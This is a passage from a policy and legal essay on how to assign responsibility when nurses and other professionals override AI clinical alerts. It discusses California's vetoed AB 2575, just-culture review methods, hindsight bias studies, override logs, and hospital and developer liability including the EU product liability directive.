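The enrolled bill would still have made it hard for hospitals to deal with a nurse who, in good faith, dismisses twice as many true alarms as colleagues do. Because the bill protected overrides, a hospital could not have disciplined the nurse for the count alone. It would have needed to show what was wrong with the nurse's practice, perhaps by using the count as evidence that the nurse's skill fell below the standard of care. The hospital could probably have offered extra training without violating the bill, as long as this did not reduce the nurse's pay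 or status.

Deleting the disclosure rules on 28 August fully resolved the complaint about paperwork and reduced compliance costs. It may also have helped the bill pass. Senators voted 18 to 10 for the bill that day, three votes short of the 21 it needed. It passed on 31 August with exactly 21.

### The governor's veto

CalMatters also reproduces Newsom's message explaining his 30 September veto. He praised Ortega's aim of preserving health workers' professional judgement, but gave two reasons why the anti-retaliation rule would not work.

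Newsom's first reason was that the bill protected workers too weakly. Other California retaliation laws forbid employers to punish someone because of a protected act, but AB 2575 would have required proof that the override was the sole reason for the punishment. This higher bar was a concession to the bill's opponents, and Newsom wrote that it would constrain the Labor Commissioner.

Newsom gave more weight to the second reason. He thought that, by linking protection to a worker's scope of practice, the bill would have left the Labor Commissioner "adjudicating the standard of care for patients" without the medical expertise to do so. This objection is partly wrong, since the enrolled text required no such ruling, but the bill did protect only decisions within the worker's scope of practice. And if a hospital gave a poor examination as its reason, the commissioner would have needed some understanding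 of nursing to judge whether that was the real one.

Labour agencies handle comparable cases. The US Labor Department investigates retaliation complaints from airline workers, even though a different agency regulates flight safety. An investigator can often tell whether an employer's explanation is a pretext without ruling on professional standards.

Still, the objection points to a trade-off that would arise in engineering or any other specialised work. The more closely a protection follows the standard of care, the more professional expertise its enforcer needs. The looser test in the Right to Override Act would require less expertise but would protect some poor decisions. A future California bill could instead let the commissioner ask a licensing board for an opinion.

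Neither of Newsom's reasons for the veto relies on deterrence or compensation. The veto left employers free to punish mistaken overrides, but Newsom did not argue in his message that they should. Bihorac also points out in Nonalgorithmic that the message gives no reason for rejecting the bill's separate rule on the defences available to developers and hospitals.

### What AB 1979 leaves unprotected

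Newsom signed AB 1979, by Assembly Member Mia Bonta, on the same day. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), should take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires clinics and doctors' offices, as well as hospitals, to preserve independent judgement whenever a clinical decision support system informs a licensed professional's care of a patient. These facilities may not use AI to do clinical work that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it.

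A hospital whose software prevented nurses from departing from a recommendation would probably break this law. It is much less clear that a hospital would break it by letting a nurse dismiss an alarm and then firing the nurse when the alarm proved true. The nurse could argue that staff do not really keep their independent judgement if any mistake could get them fired. But the law does not ban retaliation or give workers a complaint procedure.

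Its enforcement provisions give a nurse no obvious way to challenge a written warning from a hospital. Medical boards deal with violations by doctors, and a licensing board may seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Regulators also keep their other existing powers.

Another measure signed that day forbids employers to rely on AI alone when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A hospital could not let software fire a nurse for ignoring an alert, but a manager could review the case and still fire the nurse.

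A nurse fired over an override might still sue for wrongful dismissal, arguing that AB 1979 expresses a public policy favouring independent judgement. No court has had the chance to rule on that argument. Even if the argument succeeded, it would do little for a nurse whose employer responded to the override with a poor performance review or worse shifts.

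## The case for judging how the decision was made

The economic case for deterrence supports penalties only for careless overrides, so an employer who accepts it must still tell a careless override from a careful one that ended badly. People who hold a third view would ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the person knew at the time. They would not let the override or its outcome alone decide whether the person was at fault. Psychologists call having to answer for how one decided process accountability, and distinguish it from outcome accountability, which is having to answer for results.

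Many airlines and hospitals already apply a version of this rule, known as "just culture", to accidents in general. They punish gross negligence and wilful violations but not honest mistakes. Almost everyone in those industries endorses the phrase, but the tests for telling honest mistakes from punishable conduct are harder to apply.

### The substitution test

The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argued against punishing every unsafe act, because good workers often make mistakes. He also opposed a blanket amnesty, because managers who grant one lose the respect of staff, who usually know which colleagues are reckless. Reason guessed from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

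To find the others, Reason borrowed a test from Neil Johnston. Whoever applies it imagines someone from the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, in the person's place. Would the replacement have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time? If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual achieves nothing and hides faults in the system. Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

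The test is one step in Reason's decision tree, which Finland's transport regulator, Traficom, has adapted in its *Decision making chart*. Here is the tree applied to the nurse who examined a patient and then dismissed a true alarm.

| Question | The nurse's case | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Did the nurse mean to act this way? | Yes, the nurse dismissed the alarm on purpose | This was no slip, such as pressing the wrong button |
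| Did the nurse intend the result? | No | This was not sabotage |
| Had the nurse taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? | No | A yes would bring serious blame, though less if the nurse took a drug for an illness |
| Did the nurse knowingly break a safety procedure? | It depends on the hospital's rules | If so, reviewers ask whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct |
| Might a comparable nurse have done the same? | Other nurses must judge | If so, the error is blameless |
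| If not, do poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain it? | It depends on the nurse's preparation | If so, the fault lies largely with the hospital. If not, the nurse may have been negligent |
| If the error is blameless, does the nurse have a history of unsafe acts? | The nurse's record shows | If so, the nurse may need training or counselling |

The question about procedures matters most where hospitals have firm rules. Suppose nurses need a doctor's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol, as Melissa Beebe understood the rule at UC Davis. A nurse who dismissed the alarm alone while a doctor was free at the next bed might have acted recklessly. If no doctor could come for an hour and most alarms were false, Reason's decision tree would point to a system-induced violation.

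One weakness of the substitution test is that it judges people against the normal practice on their ward, which may be bad. If every nurse there has learned to close alarms from the doorway, they all pass the test.

### Error, at-risk conduct and recklessness

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aircraft maintenance, dealt with such habits more directly in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001), a guide for hospital executives. He described four overlapping kinds of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and the knowing violation of a rule. Knowing violations turned out to be a poor guide to blame. One American airline found them in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, mostly because workers had drifted into habits without realising how much risk the habits added. Breaking a rule can also be the right choice, as Adam Hart believed when he refused to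 give the fluids, and a resentful employee can do damage by following a rule known to be flawed.

Marx had settled on three categories by 2007, when PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, published the interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*. An error is inadvertent. At-risk conduct is a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is acceptable. Reckless conduct is a choice to endanger others.

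A nurse who accidentally closes the sepsis alert while trying to silence a different alarm has made an error, and the hospital should look at the screen layout. A nurse who has seen so many false alarms that a glance from the doorway now seems enough is engaging in at-risk conduct, which calls for coaching and a better tool. A nurse who sees that the patient is grey and confused but closes the alert to leave on time is reckless, and Marx would punish that nurse even if the patient was not harmed.

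The nurse who properly examined the patient fits none of Marx's three categories. That nurse did not make a slip, take a shortcut or recklessly endanger the patient. The categories describe ways of doing a task badly, but a considered judgement can prove wrong even when the person did the task well.

The European aviation law on reporting safety incidents, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), defines just culture as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". Such a culture still does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Under this definition, reviewers would expect less of a nurse in the second month of the job than of a sepsis specialist. A just culture declaration published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) applies the same standard to individual responsibility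 and adds that organisations should not judge that responsibility by the outcome.

### What to do about ordinary carelessness

All these tests protect the careful nurse, as negligence law does. They differ over a nurse who examined the patient hurriedly and missed a sign that most colleagues would have caught. Reason put possible negligence in a grey area. The British Airways policy he quotes reserved discipline for conduct that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have engaged in, which is close to the standard of care. The European regulation is more lenient, since people named in incident reports lose its protection only for wilful misconduct, or for a severe disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure to take care. The hurried nurse would probably keep that protection, but could have lost that of California's AB 2575.

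Deterrence may not work on such a nurse. Careless people do not notice the risk they are taking, so they may never think about the punishment. Marx set out this objection alongside the usual case for deterrence. He thought that experience in aviation and industrial safety supported leniency, because workers who fear discipline hide their mistakes and nobody else learns from them. Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor, had told Congress that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 2% to 3% of major errors. Reason added that punishment long after the act generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment, and a hospital's investigation can take months.

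Evidence that just culture makes work safer is weaker than its popularity suggests. At British Airways, staff filed more than three times as many safety reports in 1995 as in 1990, and the number that the airline rated as high or severe risks fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. There was no comparison airline, and other changes may explain the fall. Reason also cites a Swedish workplace where a new reporting scheme produced more suggestions for improvement but no significant drop in accidents. Five years after the European regulation took effect, a European Commission review found that people were filing more and better reports, but that organisations were having difficulty with the just culture provisions.

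Hospitals often adopt the language of just culture without practicing it. In ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior*, medication-safety specialists describe managers who assure them that a just culture is in place while the hospital's personnel policies still prescribe unjust discipline. Marx told PSNet that hospital staff judged the same lapse in hand hygiene very differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse had committed it. A test that relies on peers' judgment can reproduce such prejudices, and nurses are the most likely to suffer from them.

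### Blameless reviews in software

Software companies have gone further than hospitals in removing blame. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's guide to running large computer systems, describes how engineers write a "postmortem" after a serious failure, recording what happened, its effects, its causes and what the team will change. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then circulates it widely. The writers must assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

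Under just culture, reviewers judge whether a decision was reasonable, whereas in a blameless review they assume it was and look for what misled the person. If a nurse had dismissed a true alarm, reviewers in a Google-style review would ask why the alarm looked false. They might find that the screen showed a score without the readings behind it, or that the same alarm had sounded wrongly four times that night.

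Teams at Google commonly write a postmortem when users notice a failure, and also whenever the on-call engineer has had to intervene, for example by undoing a software release or rerouting traffic. Hospitals could usefully copy the second trigger. Reviewing overrides in the same way would cover good ones as well as bad ones, so a review would not by itself cast suspicion on anyone.

Google also rewards candour. In 2014 an engineer told a company-wide meeting that a release he pushed had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He had immediately undone the change, and colleagues gave him two small cash bonuses and a round of applause.

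Google reports that in its experience a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable, but it offers no comparison with teams that work differently. Some practitioners doubt that anyone can review failures without blame. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from a company that sells incident-response software, cites J. Paul Reed's argument that the urge to blame is too deeply rooted to remove. Reed recommends being "blame aware" instead, which means watching for one's own biases and correcting for them.

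The method suits work in which engineers can often reverse a mistake within minutes and failures seldom kill anyone. Google's chapter says reviews should not stigmatise people who produce many postmortems, so the method gives a hospital no way to deal with a nurse who repeatedly misreads early sepsis. The hospital would have to assess that nurse's competence separately.

Google also builds AI systems, but the chapter covers outages in general and sets no rule for an engineer who overrules an AI recommendation. Among organisations that use such tools, UC Davis Medical Center came close to stating such a rule when it disputed Beebe's account of its disciplinary rules, but a nurse can rely less on a reply to a news story than on a written policy.

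### Emergency authority at sea and in the air

Pilots and ship masters, by contrast, may break a rule first and explain afterwards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets an American pilot deviate from the general flight rules as far as needed to meet an emergency that requires immediate action. The pilot must send a written report if the aviation regulator asks for one. The Code's *In-flight emergency* gives drone pilots the same power and duty.

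The international convention on safety of life at sea forbids anyone, including a ship's owner or charterer, to stop the master from taking a decision that the master professionally judges necessary for safety, according to the text quoted by shipinspection.eu. An American security regulation reproduced by FindLaw protects the master's judgement in similar terms, including decisions to refuse cargo or keep people off the ship. The U.S. Coast Guard's *VTS Regulations* allow a ship to deviate from the instructions of the centres that direct shipping in busy waters if it cannot safely obey them. The ship may deviate only as far as it must to avoid endangering people, property or the environment, and it must report the deviation as soon as practicable.

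In a hospital, this model would reverse the rule that Beebe described. The nurse would depart from the protocol without waiting for a doctor's approval and account for it later. But pilots rarely face emergencies, while a nurse may dismiss alerts on every shift. Nobody could write a report on each dismissal, so a hospital would have to require reports only for overrides that carry a serious risk.

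People who have the authority to deviate from a rule can still be afraid to use it. In guidance for ships' crews, the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure most of the world's shipping, acknowledges that some masters hesitate to use their authority because they fear repercussions. It suggests that managers on shore promise their support in advance. The pilot's rule also leaves room for dispute, because the regulator can decide afterwards that the emergency did not require the deviation.

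Aviation regulators have also had to decide when a pilot should follow a machine instead of a person. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* allows a pilot to deviate from an air traffic controller's clearance when the aircraft's collision-avoidance system advises a manoeuvre, provided the pilot tells the controller as soon as possible.

In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. A controller had told the airliner's crew to descend, but the airliner's collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the cargo jet's system told its pilots to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended. German investigators named the Russian crew's mistaken override among the immediate causes,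 but they also found that the international rules and manuals on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under Reason's tree, that finding shifts much of the blame from the crew to the people who wrote the procedures.

### Reviewers who know how it ended

Each of these tests requires reviewers to judge a decision as it looked at the time. The main objection is that reviewers cannot do this once they know the outcome, and psychologists have found a good deal of evidence for that objection.

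In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, told each of the other groups that a particular ending had occurred, and asked everyone to estimate how likely each ending had been. On average, those not told the ending gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a second experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still overestimated how predictable it had been.

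Fischhoff studied estimates of probability, while Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied how people judge the decision itself. They published five experiments in 1988. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart disease. The operation would relieve his pain and was expected to add five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. Students read one version in which the man survived and another in which he died, and they tended to rate the same decision lower when he died.

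These differences were modest, about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, perhaps because each student saw both endings and could notice the inconsistency. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one ending, as a disciplinary panel does. The differences grew to about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations and appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

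Professional reviewers also judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one.

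Warning people about hindsight bias seems to help little. In a 1995 study, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged before any flood thought the risk too small to justify the cost. A majority of those told that a flood had followed called the city's decision to go without the precaution negligent. Instructing volunteers to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

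Marx describes a hospital in Dallas, Texas, that wrote the bias into policy through a points system. A nurse with more than 55 points for medication errors risked dismissal. An error that did no harm added 5 points for its outcome, and an error that killed the patient added 70. A nurse could therefore be dismissed after a patient's death whatever the nurse had done wrong, while a drunk nurse whose patient was unharmed might only receive coaching. Even the American immunity scheme for pilots who reported their own violations, as Reason quotes it, did not apply if the violation involved an accident.

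These experiments used written cases, and none involved an AI recommendation. An alarm that proved correct probably makes the problem worse, because reviewers can cite it as a reason the nurse should have known. The objection therefore holds for an ordinary panel that reads the whole file and then tries to be fair. It is weaker if the panel never learns the outcome.

### Hiding the outcome

The first remedy is for the nurse to record the reasons for the decision at the time. A note such as "examined at 02:10, pulse fast but unchanged since admission, alert and talking, recheck in an hour" shows what the nurse knew before anyone learned the result. Without it, reviewers must rely on the nurse's memory, which hindsight can also distort. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people weigh evidence more carefully when they expect to explain how they decided. Radiologists can also record their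 own reading before they see the AI's output, and mock jurors have been more willing to excuse radiologists who read the scan both before and after seeing that output.

Writing notes takes time, though, and requiring reasons only when staff override the tool makes agreeing with it easier. A hospital could reduce that pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the nurse followed the alert. It should expect some notes to contain stock phrases, and it should not treat a missing note on a busy night as proof that nobody examined the patient.

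Blind review is the second remedy. Someone outside the panel cuts off the patient's file at the moment the nurse dismissed the alarm. Several nurses with comparable experience then review the alarm, the readings and the notes, without learning whether the patient had sepsis, and write down what they would have done. If they received only cases that ended badly, they would guess the outcome, so the organiser mixes in similar cases where the dismissed alarm was false. If three out of five would also have dismissed the alarm, the nurse passes the substitution test, and the panel doesn't have to imagine what another nurse would have done.

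Hiding the outcome from reviewers is harder in a small hospital, where everybody has heard about the patient in intensive care. Two hospitals could review each other's files instead. Reviewing without knowing the outcome would also work for an engineer's decision to overrule a fault warning, provided the company had kept the readings that were on the screen.

### Judging a person by many overrides

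Even a perfectly fair reviewer can learn little about a person's judgement from one case. Suppose two nurses use the same tool with similar patients, and the stronger nurse's overrides are wrong 40% of the time and the weaker nurse's 60%. A hospital sees one mistaken override and does not know which nurse made it. If both were equally likely to have made the override, learning that it was mistaken raises the chance that it was the weaker nurse's only from 50% to 60%.

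Suppose the hospital wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly flagging the stronger nurse, and an 80% chance of detecting the weaker one. A standard approximation gives the number of overrides it must check:

n ≈ [(1.645 + 0.842) × √(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)]² ≈ 37

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% limits. Because cases come in whole numbers, an exact calculation gives a slightly higher answer, so the hospital needs about 40 overrides. It could then look more closely at anyone who got 18 or fewer right, which would flag the stronger nurse about 4% of the time and the weaker nurse about 79% of the time. If it checked ten overrides and flagged anyone with three or fewer right, it would catch the weaker nurse 38% of the time.

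A hospital should still investigate a flagged nurse before drawing a conclusion, because if it had 200 nurses, all as good as the stronger one, the rule would flag about eight by chance.

The sample must also include overrides that turned out well. If the hospital checks only those that led to an incident, nurses will appear to be wrong every time they override the AI.

No single pass mark for the share of overrides that prove right would suit every tool. A nurse who dismissed every alert from Epic's first sepsis model unread would have been right about 88% of the time. A careful nurse who missed half as many real cases would have been right 94% of the time. With the same limits on error, it would take about 140 dismissals to tell the two nurses apart. When overrides are towards caution, a low score can be good. If a nurse calls a doctor to ten patients whom the tool rated as low risk, and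 two prove to be seriously ill, catching those two early may well justify the eight unnecessary visits.

How well this method works in other fields depends on how often people override the AI and whether anyone later learns who was right. A radiologist who disagrees with software every day will soon have a useful record. An engineer may overrule only a few serious fault warnings in a year, so reviewers would have to rely on the engineer's reasoning in each case. A judge's record is always incomplete, because when a judge detains someone whom the risk score rated as safe to release, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved.

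### Override records as evidence

Notes and logs allow fairer review and help a hospital find where its tools fail. If nurses keep dismissing sepsis alerts for patients with leukaemia, as Beebe wanted to, and the tests keep coming back negative, the hospital has found a group of patients for whom the algorithm works badly. But the same log records which nurse dismissed a true alarm and when, and an employer, a licensing board or a family's lawyer may want it as evidence.

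Staff who expect what they write to be used against them will write less, or write to protect themselves. Marx gives the example of a hospital worker who labelled blood samples at the nurses' station instead of the bedside in order to turn off the lights that were bothering the patient. One tube got the wrong name. Marx suggests that if the worker had known that breaking the rule would bring discipline, the hospital might have heard that the worker had followed procedure and learned nothing about how the mix-up occurred.

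Aviation tries to solve this by separating the people who learn from reports from the people who punish. American pilots report their own errors to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA staff may phone a pilot with questions, then remove the identifying details and destroy the original report. The European regulation forbids employers to penalise staff on the basis of a report, except in serious cases of misconduct and neglect, and it restricts the use of reports in disciplinary proceedings. It leaves national criminal law in place and lets each country decide whether to extend the protection to civil and criminal cases. The European Union states in the preamble that a just culture should not absolve people of their normal responsibilities.

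These protections fit overrides imperfectly. Several cover only inadvertent violations, but a nurse who departs from a mandatory protocol does so on purpose, however good the reason. The protections also apply mainly to what someone has reported, whereas the software logs an override whether or not the nurse reports it.

In a closer equivalent at British Airways, computers scanned flight recorders for unsafe events, so the airline did not depend on pilots to report themselves. When an event was serious enough, a representative of the pilots' union discussed it with the crew, and managers did not learn the crew's names. A hospital could give its override logs to a similar go-between, who would talk to the nurse and pass on what the hospital needed to know about the tool.

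In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 already keeps analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations out of most legal proceedings, but it does not cover the patient's medical record. A court can therefore still see the nurse's 02:10 note, while a later analysis of why the alarm looked false can stay confidential. The note may be the best defence for a nurse who examined the patient properly, and an injured patient also has a fair claim to see it.

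Confidentiality conflicts with reviewing all of a person's overrides. A hospital cannot promise that nobody will link the log to individual nurses and also use it to find a nurse whose judgement is poor. A compromise could follow Reason's tree, in which a history of blameless errors leads to training or counselling rather than more blame. The go-between could know the names, offer help to a nurse whose record looks weak, and inform managers only if the nurse refused help or patients remained in danger. Staff would need to know those conditions before the first alarm sounded, because two aviation specialists quoted by Reason warn that disciplining a single person over a report could stop the others from reporting.

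## The case for holding the organisation and the developer responsible

Suppose a hospital reviews the case of the nurse who dismissed a true sepsis alarm, concludes that a careful colleague would have done the same, and takes no action. The patient still ended up in intensive care. Someone has to pay for the extra treatment, and the family will want an explanation. People who hold the fourth view look first to the hospital, which chose the tool, decided how sensitive its alarms should be and set the number of patients per nurse. They then look to the company that built the software.

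### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with automated systems often end up protecting the technology's reputation in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's cases is a mistaken override. Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off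 the pumps that the safety system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse, but objects that people tended to blame only them. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also directed workers to cut corners when testing valves, and one such test had left a valve closed that should have been open. No light in the control room showed that it was closed.

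Elish's evidence comes from news coverage and official reports on a few famous accidents, so it cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. It also concerns public perceptions more than legal liability. Elish herself gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had months to trace it before the press took notice. The nurse is in a worse position than those technicians, because the alarm was on the screen and the log records who closed it.

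### What the human is there to do

The law can encourage organisations to put a person in this position. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person might play in an automated decision: correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down, connecting the system to its users, preserving a job, reassuring the public that somebody is watching, and taking responsibility. A hospital may tell its nurses that they are there to catch the software's errors, but give them so little time or information that in practice they can only take responsibility.

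Crootof and colleagues argue that as long as courts hold the person on the spot liable, developers benefit from having one there, whether or not that person can change the result. American medical regulation gives developers a second incentive to involve a person, because software can often avoid the approval process for medical devices if it advises a health professional who can review the basis for its advice. The Duke University team behind the alert system Sepsis Watch worked with regulators to make sure it qualified as decision support.

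Crootof and colleagues also describe the collision of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017, in which ten sailors died. The ship's navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. Sailors then passed control of the steering between stations without realising it, and the ship turned unexpectedly. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

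None of this excuses every operator. Crootof and colleagues accept that people can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?*, similarly argue that the responsibility an organisation assigns to someone should never exceed that person's practical ability to decide. By this test, a nurse who needs a doctor's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol should not be held responsible for the decision, and a nurse with nine patients and a screen that shows a score without the readings behind it should be held only partly responsible. A nurse with ten quiet minutes, the full readings and the freedom to decide should answer for a careless examination.

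Green (2021) is more sceptical of relying on individuals at all. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, the policies make flawed tools seem legitimate and let agencies and vendors shift blame to frontline staff. In Green's Detroit example, police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software misidentified him, and the police chief blamed poor detective work.

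Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before anyone uses it. The public would then have to approve. A hospital that followed this procedure for Epic's first sepsis model would have needed evidence that its nurses could pick out the 12% or so of alerts that were true. Private hospitals have no obvious counterpart to public approval, although the staff committees in the Right to Override Act come close.

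Green's argument is awkward for the nurses' unions because a hospital could buy a poor tool and cite its staff's freedom to override it as proof that the tool is safe.

### The superseding-cause defence

When a patient sues over a faulty tool, its developer may argue that a clinician should have caught the error. The strongest legal version of this defence is that the clinician's failure was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent or unexpected that the earlier wrongdoer is no longer liable. Suppose the software wrongly rates a patient as low risk, the nurse trusts the rating, and the patient deteriorates. If the defence succeeds, the developer pays nothing, however bad the software was.

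California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) explains. AB 2575 would also have stopped them from putting all the blame on the human. Its enrolled text, reproduced by GovBuddy, would have barred anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system from arguing that a worker's failure to override the system was a superseding cause. The words "selected, or deployed" would have covered hospitals as well as software companies. The governor vetoed the bill, which also included protection against retaliation.

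The bill left defendants with other arguments:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about whether the tool caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it
- evidence that another person or organisation was partly at fault
- evidence of reasonable precautions, such as clear warnings to the hospital about the tool's intended use, risks and limits

The April version did not include the third item. The rule also did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians, so a doctor who had chosen a faulty tool could still have blamed a colleague for not overriding it.

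Evidence of shared fault would have mattered most. A jury might have found the developer 40% at fault and the nurse 60%. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, but the patient can collect all the medical bills and lost earnings from either one. The developer would therefore have owed damages that a successful superseding-cause defence would have spared it.

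The rule might not have changed many verdicts. Courts usually treat a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was highly unusual, and automation bias is common enough that a developer should expect some users to trust a wrong output. The rule would mainly have spared patients the expense of disputing the point.

### A matching rule for mistaken overrides

The rule in AB 2575 covered only mistaken reliance. It would not have helped a patient whose nurse dismissed a true alarm, even though the hospital or developer could similarly argue that the tool was right and that the nurse's decision to reject it broke the chain of causation.

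A matching rule could bar anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from arguing that a worker's good-faith override was a superseding cause. It could leave the same other defences open. It should probably not cover bad-faith overrides, because a designer can hardly foresee that a nurse will dismiss an alarm to leave on time.

Even with this defence removed, the patient's family would still have to prove that the hospital or the developer did something wrong that led the nurse to reject a correct output. They might show that the hospital had set the threshold so low that nearly every alert was false, that the screen hid the abnormal readings, or that nobody had told the nurses which patients the tool handled well. At Three Mile Island, a rule like this would have stopped the control room's designers from arguing that the decision to switch off the pumps ended their own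 responsibility. The rule would not make a developer liable if its tool was accurate and its display was clear.

### Four ways to place the loss

In the nurse's case, suppose the infection and the delay in treatment both caused some of the harm. Whether the patient receives any money depends on the legal system, and often on whether the nurse was careful.

Under employer liability, the patient can recover damages from the hospital if the nurse's examination was careless, but otherwise must prove that the hospital itself was at fault. The more false alarms a tool produces, the more reasonable it is for a nurse to dismiss one, and the harder it is to prove that the nurse was negligent. A hospital can therefore avoid liability because its tool is unreliable, unless courts also examine its choice of tool.

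A hospital can often prevent errors that no nurse can, which is a good reason to examine its role when an override proves mistaken. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better threshold and a clearer screen would cost $50,000 a year and prevent two missed cases, each causing $100,000 of harm. Only the hospital and the developer can make that change. Punishing nurses gives them no financial reason to do so, whereas making the hospital pay for the $200,000 of harm does.

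Employer liability does not protect the nurse from discipline, and the nurse can still end up paying the damages. In Lister v Romford Ice (1957), Britain's highest court let an employer recover damages from a lorry driver whose carelessness had injured a colleague. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. In the United States, whoever pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named nurse must report it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals and licensing boards consult. Nobody has to report a payment made only on the hospital's behalf, so the family's choice of whom to sue can affect the nurse's career.

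The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. According to a recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

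Article 13 goes further than AB 2575. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount, though it may seek a contribution from the third party under national law. A developer with a defective alarm could not reduce the patient's damages by blaming the nurse. But the patient must first prove the defect, which is hard if the alarm correctly detected sepsis. The patient would have to show that the product as a whole was less safe than people are entitled to expect, perhaps because its display made true alarms look false. Otherwise the patient would receive no compensation under the directive, but could still sue the hospital for negligence.

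Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the directive, and it covers only products that reach the market after 8 December, so most tools already in hospitals fall under the old rules. Reed Smith's summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their legislation. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Patients cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrians will have to wait for their own law.

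Liability insurance makes money available only if the policyholder is liable, so the patient of a careful nurse still gets nothing from it. It can, however, cover the developer too. The maker of IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance because its software diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician. Insurers can also charge hospitals more after a series of claims. A hospital might respond by replacing the tool or by disciplining the nurses, and the policy does not determine which. Some nurses buy their own cover, which may pay for a lawyer to defend their licence but cannot guarantee that they keep it.

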